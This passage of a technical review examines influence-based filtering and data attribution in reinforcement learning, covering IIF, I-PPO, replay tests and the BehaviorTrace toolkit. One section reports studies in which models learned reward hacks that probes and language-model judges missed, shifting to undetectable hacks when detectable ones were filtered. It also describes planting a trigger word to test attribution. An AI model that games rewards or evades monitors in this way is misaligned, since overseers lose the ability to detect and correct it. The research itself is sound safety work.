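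Hu and colleagues tested IIF with three seeds on each of six control tasks: FrozenLake, MiniGrid, Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm), Highway (driving in traffic), LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) and BipedalWalker (walking over rough ground). IIF matched standard PPO's performance in 20% to 67% fewer rounds and ended with a higher return in almost every task. Random filtering did clearly worse than no filtering.

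Fewer rounds also meant less computing time. The table compares a full PPO run with the time IIF took to reach PPO's best performance.

| Task | Negative records dropped ($p$) | Full PPO run (seconds) | IIF until it matched PPO's peak (seconds) | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 50% | 93.9 | 64.6 | 31% |
| Acrobot | 50% | 79.9 | 35.8 | 55% |
| MiniGrid | 12.5% | 378.4 | 107.4 | 72% |
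| Highway | 50% | 233.7 | 93.7 | 60% |
| LunarLander | 12.5% | 328.8 | 183.6 | 44% |
| BipedalWalker | 6.25% | 691.3 | 489.6 | 29% |

Hu and colleagues report a largest saving of 67% in their text, but their table lists 71.6% for MiniGrid. The percentages compare IIF with the whole PPO run. If PPO peaked before the last round, part of the saving comes from counting the rounds after its peak.

Liu and colleagues, most of whom also worked on the original paper, reran IIF and got less favourable results on time. They used six tasks, three of them also in the original paper, and the drop rate they had chosen for their own method. IIF needed fewer samples than PPO on all six tasks but took longer on two, including FrozenLake.

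### How much to drop

Hu and colleagues tried several values of $p$ and reported the best one for each task. They chose it using the same results they reported, so the headline figures are somewhat optimistic, especially with only three seeds. The table shows how much the choice of $p$ matters on four of the tasks. It gives the average reduction in the number of rounds IIF needed to reach the performance levels that PPO reached during training.

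| Negative records dropped | FrozenLake | Acrobot | MiniGrid | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 23.5% | 29.2% | 67.5% | 28.2% |
| 25% | 30.5% | 35.1% | 60.3% | 22.7% |
| 50% | 33.7% | 36.7% | 67.0% | 10.2% |
| 100% | 32.7% | 35.0% | 75.4% | 8.9% |

Every setting beat standard PPO on this measure. Using 12.5% for every task would have reduced the number of rounds needed by between 23% and 68%, so the benefit doesn't depend on tuning $p$ for each task, although its size does.

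Hu and colleagues conclude that dropping every negative record is suboptimal, because it slowed learning, made training unstable and worsened final performance. The table supports this clearly only for LunarLander, where dropping them all cut the benefit by about two thirds. In FrozenLake and Acrobot, the difference from the best setting was small compared with the variation between runs, and in MiniGrid, dropping them all gave the largest average reduction. The learning curves, which also show final returns and stability, are stronger evidence for their conclusion. Liu and colleagues saw a similar problem with their own method on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, where dropping half or all of the negative records gave lower final returns than no filtering.

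Hu and colleagues' explanation is that removing a group of records can have a different effect from the sum of their individual scores. Each score describes a small change around the current policy, while removing hundreds of records makes a large one. For example, suppose a policy has one parameter $x$, which starts at 0, and the target is $-(x-1)^2$, which is highest at $x = 1$. The records with positive scores move $x$ up by 1.8, and those with negative scores move it down by 1.0.

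| Records dropped | Final $x$ | Target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | $-0.04$ |
| The worst negative ones, which move $x$ down by 0.2 | 1.0 | $0$ |
| All negative ones | 1.8 | $-0.64$ |

Every negative record opposed the target at the starting point, but together the negative records also kept the update from overshooting. PPO's clipping limits overshooting but does not always prevent it.

The scores are also noisy, so the sign of a score close to zero is unreliable. Dropping all records with negative scores therefore discards many that are harmless or slightly useful. A small $p$ removes only the records with the clearest evidence against them.

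Filtering may also slow the correction of errors in the value function. Standard PPO code trains the value function on the same buffer as the policy, so dropping a record removes it from both. The lowest-scoring records often come from states where the value function is wrong, which is where it most needs data. Removing these records only from the policy's objective would avoid this problem.

### Simpler filters

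If the worst records are mainly those with wrong advantages, a filter could look for wrong advantages directly, without computing gradients. Hu and colleagues tested two such filters. Both consider only records whose PPO advantage and Monte Carlo estimate have opposite signs. One drops the records where the two estimates differ most, and the other drops those where the product of the two is most negative. To avoid playing extra episodes, they computed the Monte Carlo estimates from repeated visits within the buffer.

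In FrozenLake, both filters learned about as fast as IIF and reached a similar final return. This supports the diagnosis, since removing wrong advantages alone produced most of the benefit. In MiniGrid, both did worse than standard PPO.

Hu and colleagues offer two explanations for the failure. The Monte Carlo estimates may be too noisy in a larger task, or the influence scores may capture something beyond errors in the advantage. The estimates must be considerably noisy, because MiniGrid has about a thousand combinations of position, direction and action, so a buffer of 2,048 steps contains only about two visits to each on average. In FrozenLake, which has 16 squares and four actions, the average is at least 32. Repeating the MiniGrid test with accurate estimates from extra play would show whether noise is the whole explanation.

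They also tried reweighting records instead of dropping them, using a heuristic based on the temporal-difference error, the surprise $\delta_t$ from which PPO builds its advantages. The heuristic ranks records by $|\delta_t|$ and samples them with probability proportional to $1/\text{rank}^{0.6}$, so it samples the top record about 16 times as often as the hundredth. It comes from prioritized experience replay, a technique for agents that learn from a large store of old experience.

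This heuristic nearly matched IIF in FrozenLake, but in LunarLander it learned more slowly than standard PPO and varied more between runs. A large surprise can mean that something informative happened or that the value function is wrong. In the second case, the heuristic gives extra weight to the kind of record that IIF tends to remove.

### Detoxifying a language model

Hu and colleagues also applied IIF to GPT-Neo 2.7B, a 2021 language model that is small and weak by current standards. The task was to continue a text without writing anything toxic. They gave the model the first 10 to 15 tokens of texts from a collection of prompts that tend to provoke toxic continuations, and it wrote 30 more. The reward was a toxicity detector's raw score for the label "neutral". Hu and colleagues scored whole responses against the sequence-level target and dropped all those with negative scores, about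 half of each buffer.

The test prompts were 400 toxic comments from a different dataset, much longer than the training prompts and more likely to draw a toxic reply. A different detector scored the replies. Over three seeds, IIF reduced toxicity faster than standard PPO and reached a lower level.

The roughly fourfold speedup comes from shorter rounds and fewer of them. Filtering out half the responses cut the updates from 86 seconds per round to 40, and the full round from 88 seconds to 45. IIF also converged in 49% as many rounds as standard PPO, and to a higher reward. Together these reduced the total time to 25% of standard PPO's. IIF matched standard PPO's performance in 33% of the rounds and 17% of the time, a nearly sixfold speedup.

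Dropping a random half of the responses would shorten each round just as much, so choosing which responses to drop helps only by reducing the number of rounds. The speedup also depends on the drop rate. When Liu and colleagues trained the same model with a 10% drop rate, IIF was only slightly faster than standard training.

It is also unclear how well these results carry over to current uses of reinforcement learning. A detector can score 30 tokens of text fairly directly, but a single score for a long chain of reasoning can combine useful and harmful steps.

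### I-PPO

Shu and colleagues developed I-PPO for reasoning problems. In each round, the model writes eight responses to each of 64 questions, for a buffer of 512 responses. I-PPO scores each response by how well its gradient aligns with the gradient from a validation set of human-preferred solutions, then drops every response with a negative score.

It also reweights the responses that remain. The weight of response $i$ is its score divided by the average score of the kept responses:

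$$w_i = \frac{I_i}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} I_k},$$

where $K$ is the number of kept responses. Suppose five responses score $0.6$, $0.3$, $0.1$, $-0.2$ and $-0.4$. I-PPO drops the last two. The other three have an average score of $0.33$, so their weights are $1.8$, $0.9$ and $0.3$. These weights multiply the PPO objective and average to 1.

Since the score is a gradient product, a response with a large gradient usually gets a large weight. Doubling the size of a response's gradient doubles its score and, if the average barely changes, its weight too. Its effect on the update is then four times as large. Reweighting can therefore let a few responses dominate a round.

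Shu and colleagues tested I-PPO on five models that had 1 to 8 billion parameters and had already been through supervised training. The tasks covered mathematics, physics and common-sense questions about human behaviour. The table shows the percentage of sampled answers that were correct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | PPO | I-PPO |
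|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rho 1B | 39.3 | 39.7 | 40.3 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.0 | 61.3 | 62.0 | 68.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 55.6 | 61.1 | 59.1 | 69.9 |
| Phi-3 4B | 65.4 | 68.9 | 67.7 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.0 | 51.1 | 55.7 | 68.3 |

The gains over PPO ranged from 5.7 to 12.6 percentage points. They were smaller for the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the eight. For Llama 3, that share rose from 87.6% to 90.4%. I-PPO mostly made the models give correct answers more often to questions they could already solve some of the time.

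Shu and colleagues report a statistically significant improvement in 36 of 45 settings, each a combination of model, dataset and measure. Their standard errors come from five runs of the trained model, so they seem to have trained once and sampled answers five times. If so, the tests account for randomness in the answers but not for differences between training runs. It is somewhat reassuring that the results are consistent across five models, since five lucky training runs are unlikely.

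### What I-PPO removes

Shu and colleagues had GPT-4o check responses with correct answers for three reasoning flaws: wrong steps that happened to lead to the right answer, nonsensical reasoning, and shortcuts that skip necessary steps. Its labels agreed with human labels for 93 of 100 responses.

Shortcuts, wrong steps and nonsensical reasoning were all generally more common among the dropped responses, although nonsensical reasoning was rare in both groups. In mathematics, 27.3% of the correct responses that I-PPO dropped for Llama 3 contained shortcuts, compared with 11.4% of those it kept. Wrong steps appeared in 2.1% of the dropped responses and 0.8% of the kept ones. For Rho 1B, the smallest model, shortcuts appeared in 30.4% of the dropped responses and 18.8% of the kept ones, and wrong steps in 9.1% and 3.6%.

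The scores therefore carry some information about the quality of the reasoning, but the filter is imprecise. About 70% of the correct responses it dropped for Llama 3 had none of the three flaws. Shortcuts, by far the most common flaw, are not always errors. One example is a response stating that a shop has three dogs for every two cats and 14 cats, so it has 21 dogs. This is correct and easy to follow, but shorter than a solution that writes out each calculation.

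The filter also became stricter as training went on. For Rho 1B on GSM8K, responses with positive scores clearly outnumbered those with negative scores during the first 100 steps. Between steps 200 and 300, negative scores became more common than positive ones, and most scores were close to zero. I-PPO stops training when no response in the buffer has a positive score, which Shu and colleagues describe as intrinsic early stopping. This saves time, but the stopping point depends on the likelihood the model assigns to the validation solutions. A model could reach it while its accuracy is still rising, for instance if it solves problems in a style unlike the validation set's.

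### Where I-PPO's advantage comes from

Shu and colleagues compared I-PPO with several alternatives, mainly on Rho 1B. Dropping a random half of each buffer gave worse results, so training on less data doesn't explain the gain. Keeping the filter but weighting all remaining responses equally also reduced performance, including on the four larger models. Using 75% of the validation set worked nearly as well as using all of it.

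Shu and colleagues also tested ordinary PPO with a process reward model, a separate model that grades the steps of a solution as well as its answer. This combination came close to I-PPO overall but did badly on physics and common-sense questions, because the reward model was trained for mathematics. They conclude that I-PPO acts as a process reward that needs no training and works in any domain. However, I-PPO still needs a different form of supervision, human-preferred solutions from the domain in question.

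These solutions make the comparison with PPO uneven. During reinforcement learning, ordinary PPO uses only the correctness of its final answers, while I-PPO also uses worked solutions to filter and weight every update. Part of the gain may come from this extra information rather than from attribution. For datasets without an official validation set, Shu and colleagues set aside 10% of the training data to provide the solutions.

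None of their ablations separates the two. A suitable control would train PPO with an additional supervised loss on the same validation solutions. If it performed as well as I-PPO, the influence scores would be just one way of using those solutions. This question doesn't arise for IIF, because it takes its target from the rollout buffer and uses no data that PPO doesn't.

### Filtering against a trait

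All of these experiments use filtering to improve performance. Filtering could in principle also suppress a trait such as sycophancy, by computing each rollout's influence on the trait target and dropping the rollouts with the most positive scores. No published experiment appears to have done this during reinforcement learning. The detoxification experiment comes close, since toxicity is a trait, but its filtering helped reduce something the reward already penalized.

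The nearest alternative filters rollouts by their content. In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) filter out responses with too much padding, which is reasoning that continues after the model could already give the right answer. To find that point, they cut responses off at each step and asked the model for its answer. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to recognize the steps after that point. During GRPO, a frozen copy of the original model processes each response, and the probe uses the copy's activity to estimate how much of the response is padding. If the estimate is above a threshold, the response gets zero reward and zero advantage.

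On a set of programming problems, the share of responses that the probe classified as padded fell from 26.7% to 7.6%. Because training had used the same probe, Parekh and Goyal also had GPT-4.1 judge 100 responses from each model without seeing the probe's scores. It rated 49% as free of padding after ordinary GRPO and 73% after filtering. A length penalty shortened responses but raised the padded share to 37.4%. The model trained with filtering solved 24 of 131 test problems and the one trained with ordinary GRPO solved 28, but with only one training run for each, the difference could easily be due to chance.

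This method removes responses in a way that avoids the problem with unbalanced groups described earlier. Suppose two of four answers are right and one of those two is padded. Its reward becomes zero, so the group's rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with advantages of $+1.73$, $-0.58$, $-0.58$ and $-0.58$. The method then sets the padded answer's advantage to zero. The other three advantages sum to $+0.58$, so the group still has a positive advantage to balance the negative ones.

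An influence score could detect rollouts that encourage padding without containing any, which the probe can't. For example, a concise but wrong answer contains no padding, so the probe doesn't filter it out. GRPO then makes that answer less likely, which may also make concise writing in general less likely, so the answer could get a positive influence score when padding is the target.

Two other papers filter out reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the task, but they filter only once rather than in every round. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) uses gradients to detect hacking in responses sampled from one checkpoint, removes those responses, and fine-tunes the model on the rest. *Countdown-Code* (2026) removes examples of hacking from the supervised training data before reinforcement learning begins, which kept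 hacking close to zero throughout the later run.

A model can adapt to a filter applied during training. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that models learned to hack in ways that probes and language-model judges missed. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports that when detectable hacks were filtered out, models in small test environments used undetectable ones almost exclusively. An influence filter could have the same weakness. If its target contrasts openly flattering responses with neutral ones, the filter may keep rollouts that teach the model to agree politely with false claims.

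Removing the rollouts that were rewarded for a planted behaviour can reduce that behaviour. In an earlier version of his GRPO experiment with a nonsense word, Nautiyal gave some rollouts a bonus for using the word and later retrained without them. The share of test prompts that produced the word fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other rollouts changed nothing. But Nautiyal already knew which rollouts had received the bonus, and his gradient scores did not reliably identify them.

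A trait that the reward favours would be harder to filter out. In the earlier group of six flattering and two honest responses, all eight gradients pushed toward flattery. A filter that removed every response with a positive trait score would discard the whole group, and the model would learn nothing from that prompt. Filtering is more promising when only some of the successful responses promote the trait, since the model can still learn the task from the others.

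## Testing whether the scores are right

Rerunning a round without a record measures that record's contribution, so the most direct test of influence scores is to compare them with the results of such reruns.

### Replaying a round

With the round's starting state, buffer and minibatch order saved, the procedure is short.

1. Replay the round a few times with nothing removed. Any difference in the final target value is numerical noise, which sets the smallest effect the test can detect.
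2. Choose a set of records and add up their influence scores. The predicted change in the target from removing them is minus this sum.
3. Replay the round from the same start without those records, keeping the minibatch divisor and the other advantages unchanged.
4. Compute the target at the new final parameters and compare the change with the prediction.
5. Repeat this for many sets of records.

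None of these steps needs new rollouts, because the buffer is already complete and a target such as the log-probability of an action depends only on the parameters and on stored states or text. The true expected return would be harder to use, because measuring it takes fresh episodes and adds noise. In FrozenLake, a success rate of 50% measured over 1,000 episodes has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, and one record out of 2,048 is unlikely to change it by that much.

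At 86 seconds per replay, testing 50 sets of responses from one round of the toxicity experiment would take about 72 minutes.

A rank correlation between predicted and measured changes shows whether the scores put the sets in the right order, but not whether the predictions have the right size, since doubling every prediction leaves the ranking unchanged. Plotting measured against predicted changes also checks their size. If the scores include the factor $\eta/b$, the points should lie near a line with a slope of 1. With Adam and one step per buffer, the slope will be below 1 even for good scores, because most of a record's effect comes in later rounds.

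In GRPO, if you remove a single response, you have to decide whether to recompute the advantages of the rest of its group. Removing all the responses to a prompt avoids this decision, since no other group's advantages depend on them.

Few researchers have tested within-round scores in this way. Liu and colleagues removed single records, replayed the training on the stored rollouts, and compared the results with gradient-product scores. The scores correlated highly with the measured effects over one round, but not over longer periods of up to five rounds. The one-round result is the best direct support for within-round scores so far, but it comes from a version of PPO without clipping, which is easier to approximate with gradients. The similar replay test by Deng and colleagues, described earlier, covered only supervised learning.

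### Why groups give a clearer signal

Removing more records usually changes the target more, but the numerical noise in a replay does not grow in proportion to the number removed. If 100 records have similar scores with the same sign, removing them all should change the target about 100 times as much as removing one. In a random set of 100, positive and negative scores partly cancel, so the typical effect is only about ten times as large.

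Removing records in groups is even more useful when a test includes new rollouts. Liu and colleagues say the effect of one record is then usually negligible compared with the randomness of the environment, so in one of their two-round tests they removed thousands of records at a time.

The drawback is that the effect of removing a group may not equal the sum of its members' effects. Suppose a policy has one parameter $x$, the target is the log-probability of action 1, and two nearly identical records each raise $x$ by 1.

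| Records used | Final $x$ | Probability of action 1 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.50 | $-0.69$ |
| One | 1 | 0.73 | $-0.31$ |
| Both | 2 | 0.88 | $-0.13$ |

Removing either record alone lowers the target by 0.19, but removing both lowers it by 0.57, three times as much. Each record therefore looks unimportant as long as the other is in the buffer.

*Simfluence* (2023) describes additivity as a simplifying assumption of common attribution methods and cites a 2019 finding that influence scores systematically underestimated the effects of changing groups of data. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, trace the assumption to the first-order approximation. If removing record $i$ shifts the parameters by $\delta_i$, a second-order approximation for a set $S$ is

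$$\Delta f(S) \approx \sum_{i \in S} \nabla f^\top \delta_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \in S}\sum_{j \in S} \delta_i^\top H_f\, \delta_j,$$

where $H_f$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the target. The first sum is the usual additive prediction. The second has a term for every pair of records, which is large when both shift the parameters in similar directions and the target is strongly curved there.

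Heo and colleagues compared both approximations with retraining on six combinations of dataset and model, with models ranging from logistic regression to a small image network. The approximation with pairwise terms ranked the effects of removing groups substantially better in all six.

If a round has a single SGD step and a fixed divisor, the records' parameter shifts add up exactly, so only the curvature of the target can make their effects on it non-additive. In longer rounds, a record also affects the other records' later gradients and which of those records PPO clips. Gradient products omit both of these effects.

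A group's total score can also be misleading when large positive and negative scores cancel. Suppose 100 records score $+1$ and another 100 score $-1$, for a total of 0. If the positive scores are 10% too high, the true total is about $-9$. The same relative error in 200 scores near zero would hardly change the total. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, use the variance of the scores within a group to tell these cases apart. Groups with more variance tended to have larger prediction errors, although the predictions were compared with a local approximation to retraining, not with actual retraining.

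It helps to test sets of several sizes, some random and some made up of records with similar scores. If the predictions are accurate for ten records but not for 500, the individual scores may be fine, and the likely problem is the assumption that they add up. If the predictions fail for small sets with large scores, the scores are wrong.

### Better training is weaker evidence

The filtering experiments in the previous section show that removing low-scoring records often improves training. A filter can do this even if many of its scores are wrong. Suppose a buffer has 500 records that each raise the target by 1 unit and 500 that each lower it by 1, so the full update leaves the target unchanged. A scoring method that gets the sign right only 60% of the time would keep 300 helpful records and 200 harmful ones, so the filtered update would raise the target by 100 units.

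Filtering out records can also reduce the number of gradient steps, give more weight to the remaining records, or unbalance the advantages within a GRPO group. Random filtering controls for the amount of data but not for all of these changes. In Jia and colleagues' experiment with reversed rewards, for example, the filter improved training for reasons that probably had little to do with detecting the reversed groups.

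Hu and colleagues came closer to a direct test with their single-round filtering, but they checked only whether the test return improved. They did not compare the size of the change with a prediction or test smaller sets of records. Their result supports the filter as a whole, but it is not enough to explain why a model changed.

### A behaviour with known causes

Another way to test attribution is to plant a behaviour in a model and check whether attribution finds the rollouts that caused it. Nautiyal did this with BehaviorTrace, an open toolkit for evaluating attribution in GRPO. He trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, to answer "QZXBT" to prompts containing the nonsense word "frobnitz".

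The model first went through supervised training on ten examples of the association, then 1,000 steps of GRPO with four groups of four responses per step. During the first 200 steps, a random half of the responses were eligible for a bonus of 8 and received it if they contained QZXBT. The attribution methods had to find these boosted responses, about 9% of all responses in the run, as the causes.

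Nautiyal repeated the training with three random seeds. All three models learned the behaviour, but to different degrees. On 20 test prompts containing "frobnitz", they produced QZXBT 100%, 40% and 70% of the time.

The retraining check mentioned earlier confirmed that the boosted responses as a group contributed to the behaviour. The check used an older set of runs, in which the bonus was available throughout training. In one run, the model retrained without the boosted responses still produced the word on about 65% of test prompts, because the supervised examples had already taught it the association.

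It is also doubtful that every boosted response was a cause. Half of the early responses were eligible and between 43% and 47% received the bonus, so nearly all the eligible ones contained the word. In many groups, all four responses must have contained it. If two of those four got the bonus and the rewards were otherwise equal, the advantages were $+1$, $+1$, $-1$ and $-1$. The update would have made two responses with the word more likely and the other two less likely, which would have taught the model little about the word.

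### Gradient size as a confound

In the first test, Nautiyal recorded one gradient for each training step and gave all 16 responses in the step the same score. He then selected as many top-scoring responses as there were boosted ones and calculated the precision, the share of those selected that were boosted.

The experiment compared three targeted methods. Cosine similarity compares the direction of a step's gradient with that of the target's gradient. TracInCP is a version of TracIn that uses saved checkpoints, and the TRAK-style method also corrects for directions that many gradients share. A control ranked the steps by gradient size alone, with no target.

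| Seed | Cosine similarity | TRAK-style | TracInCP | Gradient size only | Chance | Best possible with one score per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.404 | 0.399 | 0.402 | 0.422 | 0.094 | 0.582 |
| 1 | 0.383 | 0.384 | 0.392 | 0.396 | 0.094 | 0.572 |
| 2 | 0.421 | 0.415 | 0.413 | 0.385 | 0.086 | 0.551 |

The targeted methods scored more than four times chance, but the control, which used gradient size alone, scored 4.2 to 4.5 times chance and beat the best targeted method on two of the three seeds.

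This happened because a GRPO group has a reward gradient only when its rewards are unequal, and the bonus made rewards unequal in groups that might otherwise have had equal ones. Steps with the bonus therefore tended to have larger gradients, whatever behaviour the bonus rewarded. A random bonus unrelated to QZXBT could have produced a similar pattern.

When Nautiyal restricted the test to the early steps in which the bonus was available, every method scored within about 0.03 of chance. Chance was higher here, at 0.47, 0.47 and 0.43 for the three seeds, because nearly half the responses in these steps were boosted. Picking responses at random from the first 200 steps would therefore have given higher precision than any of the methods in the table.

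However, the restricted test had little chance of succeeding. All the responses in a step shared one score, so no method could separate the boosted ones from the others. Even a perfect ranking of the steps would have beaten chance by only about 0.11. The test shows that one gradient per step can't identify individual responses, but a gradient for each response might still do so.

Cosine similarity is a common way to control for gradient size. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) notes that LESS, a method for selecting instruction-tuning data, uses it so that long answers don't dominate. In BehaviorTrace, however, cosine similarity and plain dot products gave the same step-level precision to three decimal places.

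A response with a larger gradient moves the parameters more, so a score that estimates its contribution to an update should take gradient size into account. Size becomes a confound when someone interprets a high score as evidence that the response is related to a particular behaviour. The size-only control shows how much of a ranking depends on the target.

BehaviorTrace also included a baseline called "local-buffer", based on Hu and colleagues' framework. This baseline scored zero on all three seeds, but it was limited to a window of responses from late in training, after the bonus had ended, so it couldn't select any of the boosted ones. The result therefore doesn't test within-round gradient scores. Such a test would score the 16 responses in one early step and compare the scores with replays of that step.

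### Fluency as a confound

Nautiyal next computed a separate gradient for each response. The training logs contained no text, so he generated new responses from the model saved at step 100. He tested whether a method would rank a response containing QZXBT above one without it from the same group. He scored each method by AUC, the share of such pairs it ranks correctly, where 0.5 is chance.

This task is easier than finding causes, since a simple text search would get every pair right. It is also less relevant, because the model was never trained on the new responses, and they are labelled by whether they show the behaviour, not whether they taught it to the model.

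Even so, the gradient methods did no better than fluency, which Nautiyal measured as the average log-probability of a response's tokens. For seed 2, fluency had an AUC of 0.724, gradient size 0.721, and the two versions of cosine similarity 0.669 and 0.652. Fluency also matched or beat the gradient methods for the other two seeds.

By step 100, between 82% and 93% of the responses contained QZXBT, so a response without it tended to have a low probability. Anything that tracks probability will therefore separate the two kinds of response, even if it doesn't represent the behaviour. If this explanation is right, fluency should be less useful when the behaviour is less common. The AUC for fluency was lowest for seed 2, where 82% of responses contained the word, but three models are too few to establish the pattern.

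Nautiyal then removed the part of each score that a linear relationship with fluency could explain. For the direction scores, he used a target built from pairs of sentences that differed only in the trigger word. The table gives the resulting AUCs with 95% confidence intervals.

| Score | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient direction | 0.486 (0.415–0.570) | 0.624 (0.548–0.700) | 0.629 (0.573–0.688) |
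| Gradient size | 0.726 (0.655–0.787) | 0.524 (0.428–0.615) | 0.737 (0.684–0.789) |

Direction was better than chance on seeds 1 and 2, and gradient size was better than chance on seeds 0 and 2. Before the experiment, Nautiyal had defined success as direction beating both chance and gradient size, with a confidence interval no wider than 0.15. No seed met this standard. Seed 1 came closest, but its interval was 0.152 wide.

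The result could also change without retraining. When Nautiyal generated a new set of responses from the seed 1 model, the AUC for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which was no longer clearly above chance.

The two results for seed 1 differ by 0.10, which could plausibly be chance, since each has a standard error of roughly 0.04. The verdict changed mainly because it depended on whether an interval included 0.5. For gradient size, by contrast, the difference between 0.524 on seed 1 and 0.737 on seed 2 is too large to be sampling error alone, so the models, or at least their states at step 100, seem to have differed. A confidence interval from one set of responses can't account for either kind of variation between repetitions.

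### Where the signal survived

Scoring only the tokens of the trigger word, QZXBT, gave more consistent results. Nautiyal compared the gradient of those tokens with two targets. The in-context target came from occurrences of the word in the model's own responses, and the constructed target came from placing the word at the start of a reply. The table shows the cosine similarities.

| Target | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
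|---|---|---|---|
| In context | $+0.230$ | $+0.114$ | $+0.295$ |
| Constructed | $-0.027$ | $+0.002$ | $-0.111$ |

Compressing the gradients into sketches of this length introduces an error of about 0.004, which is far smaller than the in-context similarities. The constructed target failed on every seed and pointed the wrong way on two of them, most clearly on seed 2.

Context matters because the gradient depends on the model's internal activations as well as on the word. The same word can produce different inputs to a layer at the start of a reply and in the middle of a sentence. If those inputs are nearly orthogonal, the ghost dot product is close to zero, even when the error signals at the layer's outputs match.

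Some of the agreement with the in-context target is expected because both gradients come from the same word in similar sentences. The model also uses the same parameters to read and to produce each token, which may strengthen the agreement for a one-word behaviour. This result shows that gradients can be used to detect the behaviour where it occurs, and that the rest of a long response can hide it. It doesn't show that token-level scores can identify which rollouts the model learned the behaviour from.

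An earlier version of the code could not have found even this signal because it saved only the first 65,536 entries of each gradient. Those entries covered about 43 tokens in the model's vocabulary and none of the tokens in the trigger word. Nautiyal replaced the truncated gradients with a sketch that uses every entry.

The study covers one model with 1.5 billion parameters, one algorithm and one artificial behaviour. The analysis of single responses uses one checkpoint per run and tests cosine similarity but not TracInCP or the TRAK-style method. Nautiyal is an independent researcher working alone, and nobody seems to have repeated the study yet. The study's negative results come from searching a whole run for the causes of a behaviour, which is a different question from local attribution. But size and fluency can also mislead within a round, and controls for them are easy to add.

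### A checklist for researchers

Replaying a round should come first where possible, because it measures the effect the scores are meant to predict. The other checks are adapted from Nautiyal's list to suit scores from a single round.

- Replay at least one early and one late round without selected sets of records. Compare both the ranking and the size of the predicted changes with the measured ones.
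- Rank the records by gradient size alone. If this finds the same records as the targeted scores, the target has added little.
- Rank language-model responses by their average token log-probability. If this works about as well as the influence scores, compare responses of similar probability.
- Calculate the chance level and the best achievable result before setting a threshold for success. In GRPO, count only groups with unequal rewards, because the others have no reward gradient to score.
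- Check that the saved or compressed gradients include the parameters that the behaviour uses. Comparing a few exact inner products with the compressed ones will also reveal numerical problems.
- Build the target from places where the behaviour occurs in the model's own responses. If it shows in only a few tokens, score those tokens separately.
- Repeat the analysis with several training seeds and, if it uses newly generated responses, several sets of them per model. Report every result, including those that disagree.

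## Estimating effects that carry over into later rounds

Replaying a round shows how a record changed the policy by the end of that round. The record's effect can then fade, grow or change sign as training continues.

### When the one-round answer is wrong

In LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task, Liu and colleagues removed single steps from training and measured the effect on the target over increasing numbers of rounds. Two steps that helped stabilize the lander looked harmful after one round but proved beneficial over several.

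They also found that one-round scores systematically overrate steps from late in an episode, so some late steps that look helpful over one round count as harmful over a longer period. One possible reason is that a small change early in an episode alters everything after it, so a policy that is still learning may soon stop reaching the late states in its old rollouts. It returns to the opening states in every episode.

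The two examples show that a correct one-round score can predict a record's later effect poorly. Both findings come from one task, and two examples are too few to show how often the sign changes.

### Leaving out a record over several rounds

To define the later effect, Liu and colleagues use a quantity they call RL-LOO:

$$\text{RL-LOO}(z) = f(\theta_T^{-z}) - f(\theta_T).$$

Here $\theta_T$ are the parameters after the last round $T$, and $\theta_T^{-z}$ are the parameters from a run that leaves record $z$ out of one minibatch and collects its own rollouts in every later round. If the target measures something desirable, a positive value means the record was harmful.

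The definition concerns one use of a record because the same record can have a different effect early in training than late. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) makes this point for supervised learning. That paper also removes an example from a single training step and follows the effect to the end of training, but the removal doesn't change the data used in later steps.

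*Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper by four of the six researchers behind RL-LOO, kept the later data fixed in reinforcement learning too. Its "replay-LOO" removes a record and repeats several rounds of training on the stored rollout buffers. The paper's attribution scores correlated strongly with the results of this retraining. Rege points out that this approach extends attribution over time but still omits the sampling effect, because the changed policy collects no new rollouts.

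*Understanding Data Influence in Reinforcement Finetuning* uses a different unit, the training example, and starts from how removing one would change a language model's final training reward. After several approximations, the score measures how well the example's gradient aligns with the average gradient of all the training examples. This is close to the one-round score that uses the buffer as its own reference, even though the original quantity concerned the whole run.

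### Following a change from round to round

RL-IF, Liu and colleagues' estimator for RL-LOO, tracks how the parameters shift when a record is given slightly less weight. Within the record's own round, this is the calculation described earlier, in which each step after the record's use multiplies the shift by $I - \eta H$.

In every later round, the shift also changes which data the policy collects. This adds a second term:

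$$\Delta_{t,j} = \underbrace{(I - \eta H_{t,j})\,\Delta_{t,j-1}}_{\text{optimization}} + \underbrace{S_{t,j}\,\Delta_{t,0}}_{\text{sampling}}.$$

$\Delta_{t,j}$ is the shift after step $j$ of round $t$, and $\Delta_{t,0}$ is the shift at the start of that round, when the policy collects its rollouts. The matrix $S_{t,j}$ is

$$S_{t,j} = \frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{x \in B_{t,j}} g_x(\theta_{t,j-1})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\theta_t}(a_x \mid s_x)^{\top}.$$

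Multiplying $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\theta_t}(a_x \mid s_x)$ by the shift $\Delta_{t,0}$ gives the relative change in the probability of action $a_x$. If the shifted policy would take that action 2% more often, the formula gives that record's gradient 2% more weight.

The buffer is already complete in the record's own round, so the sampling term is zero there, and attributing that round's update involves only the optimization term.

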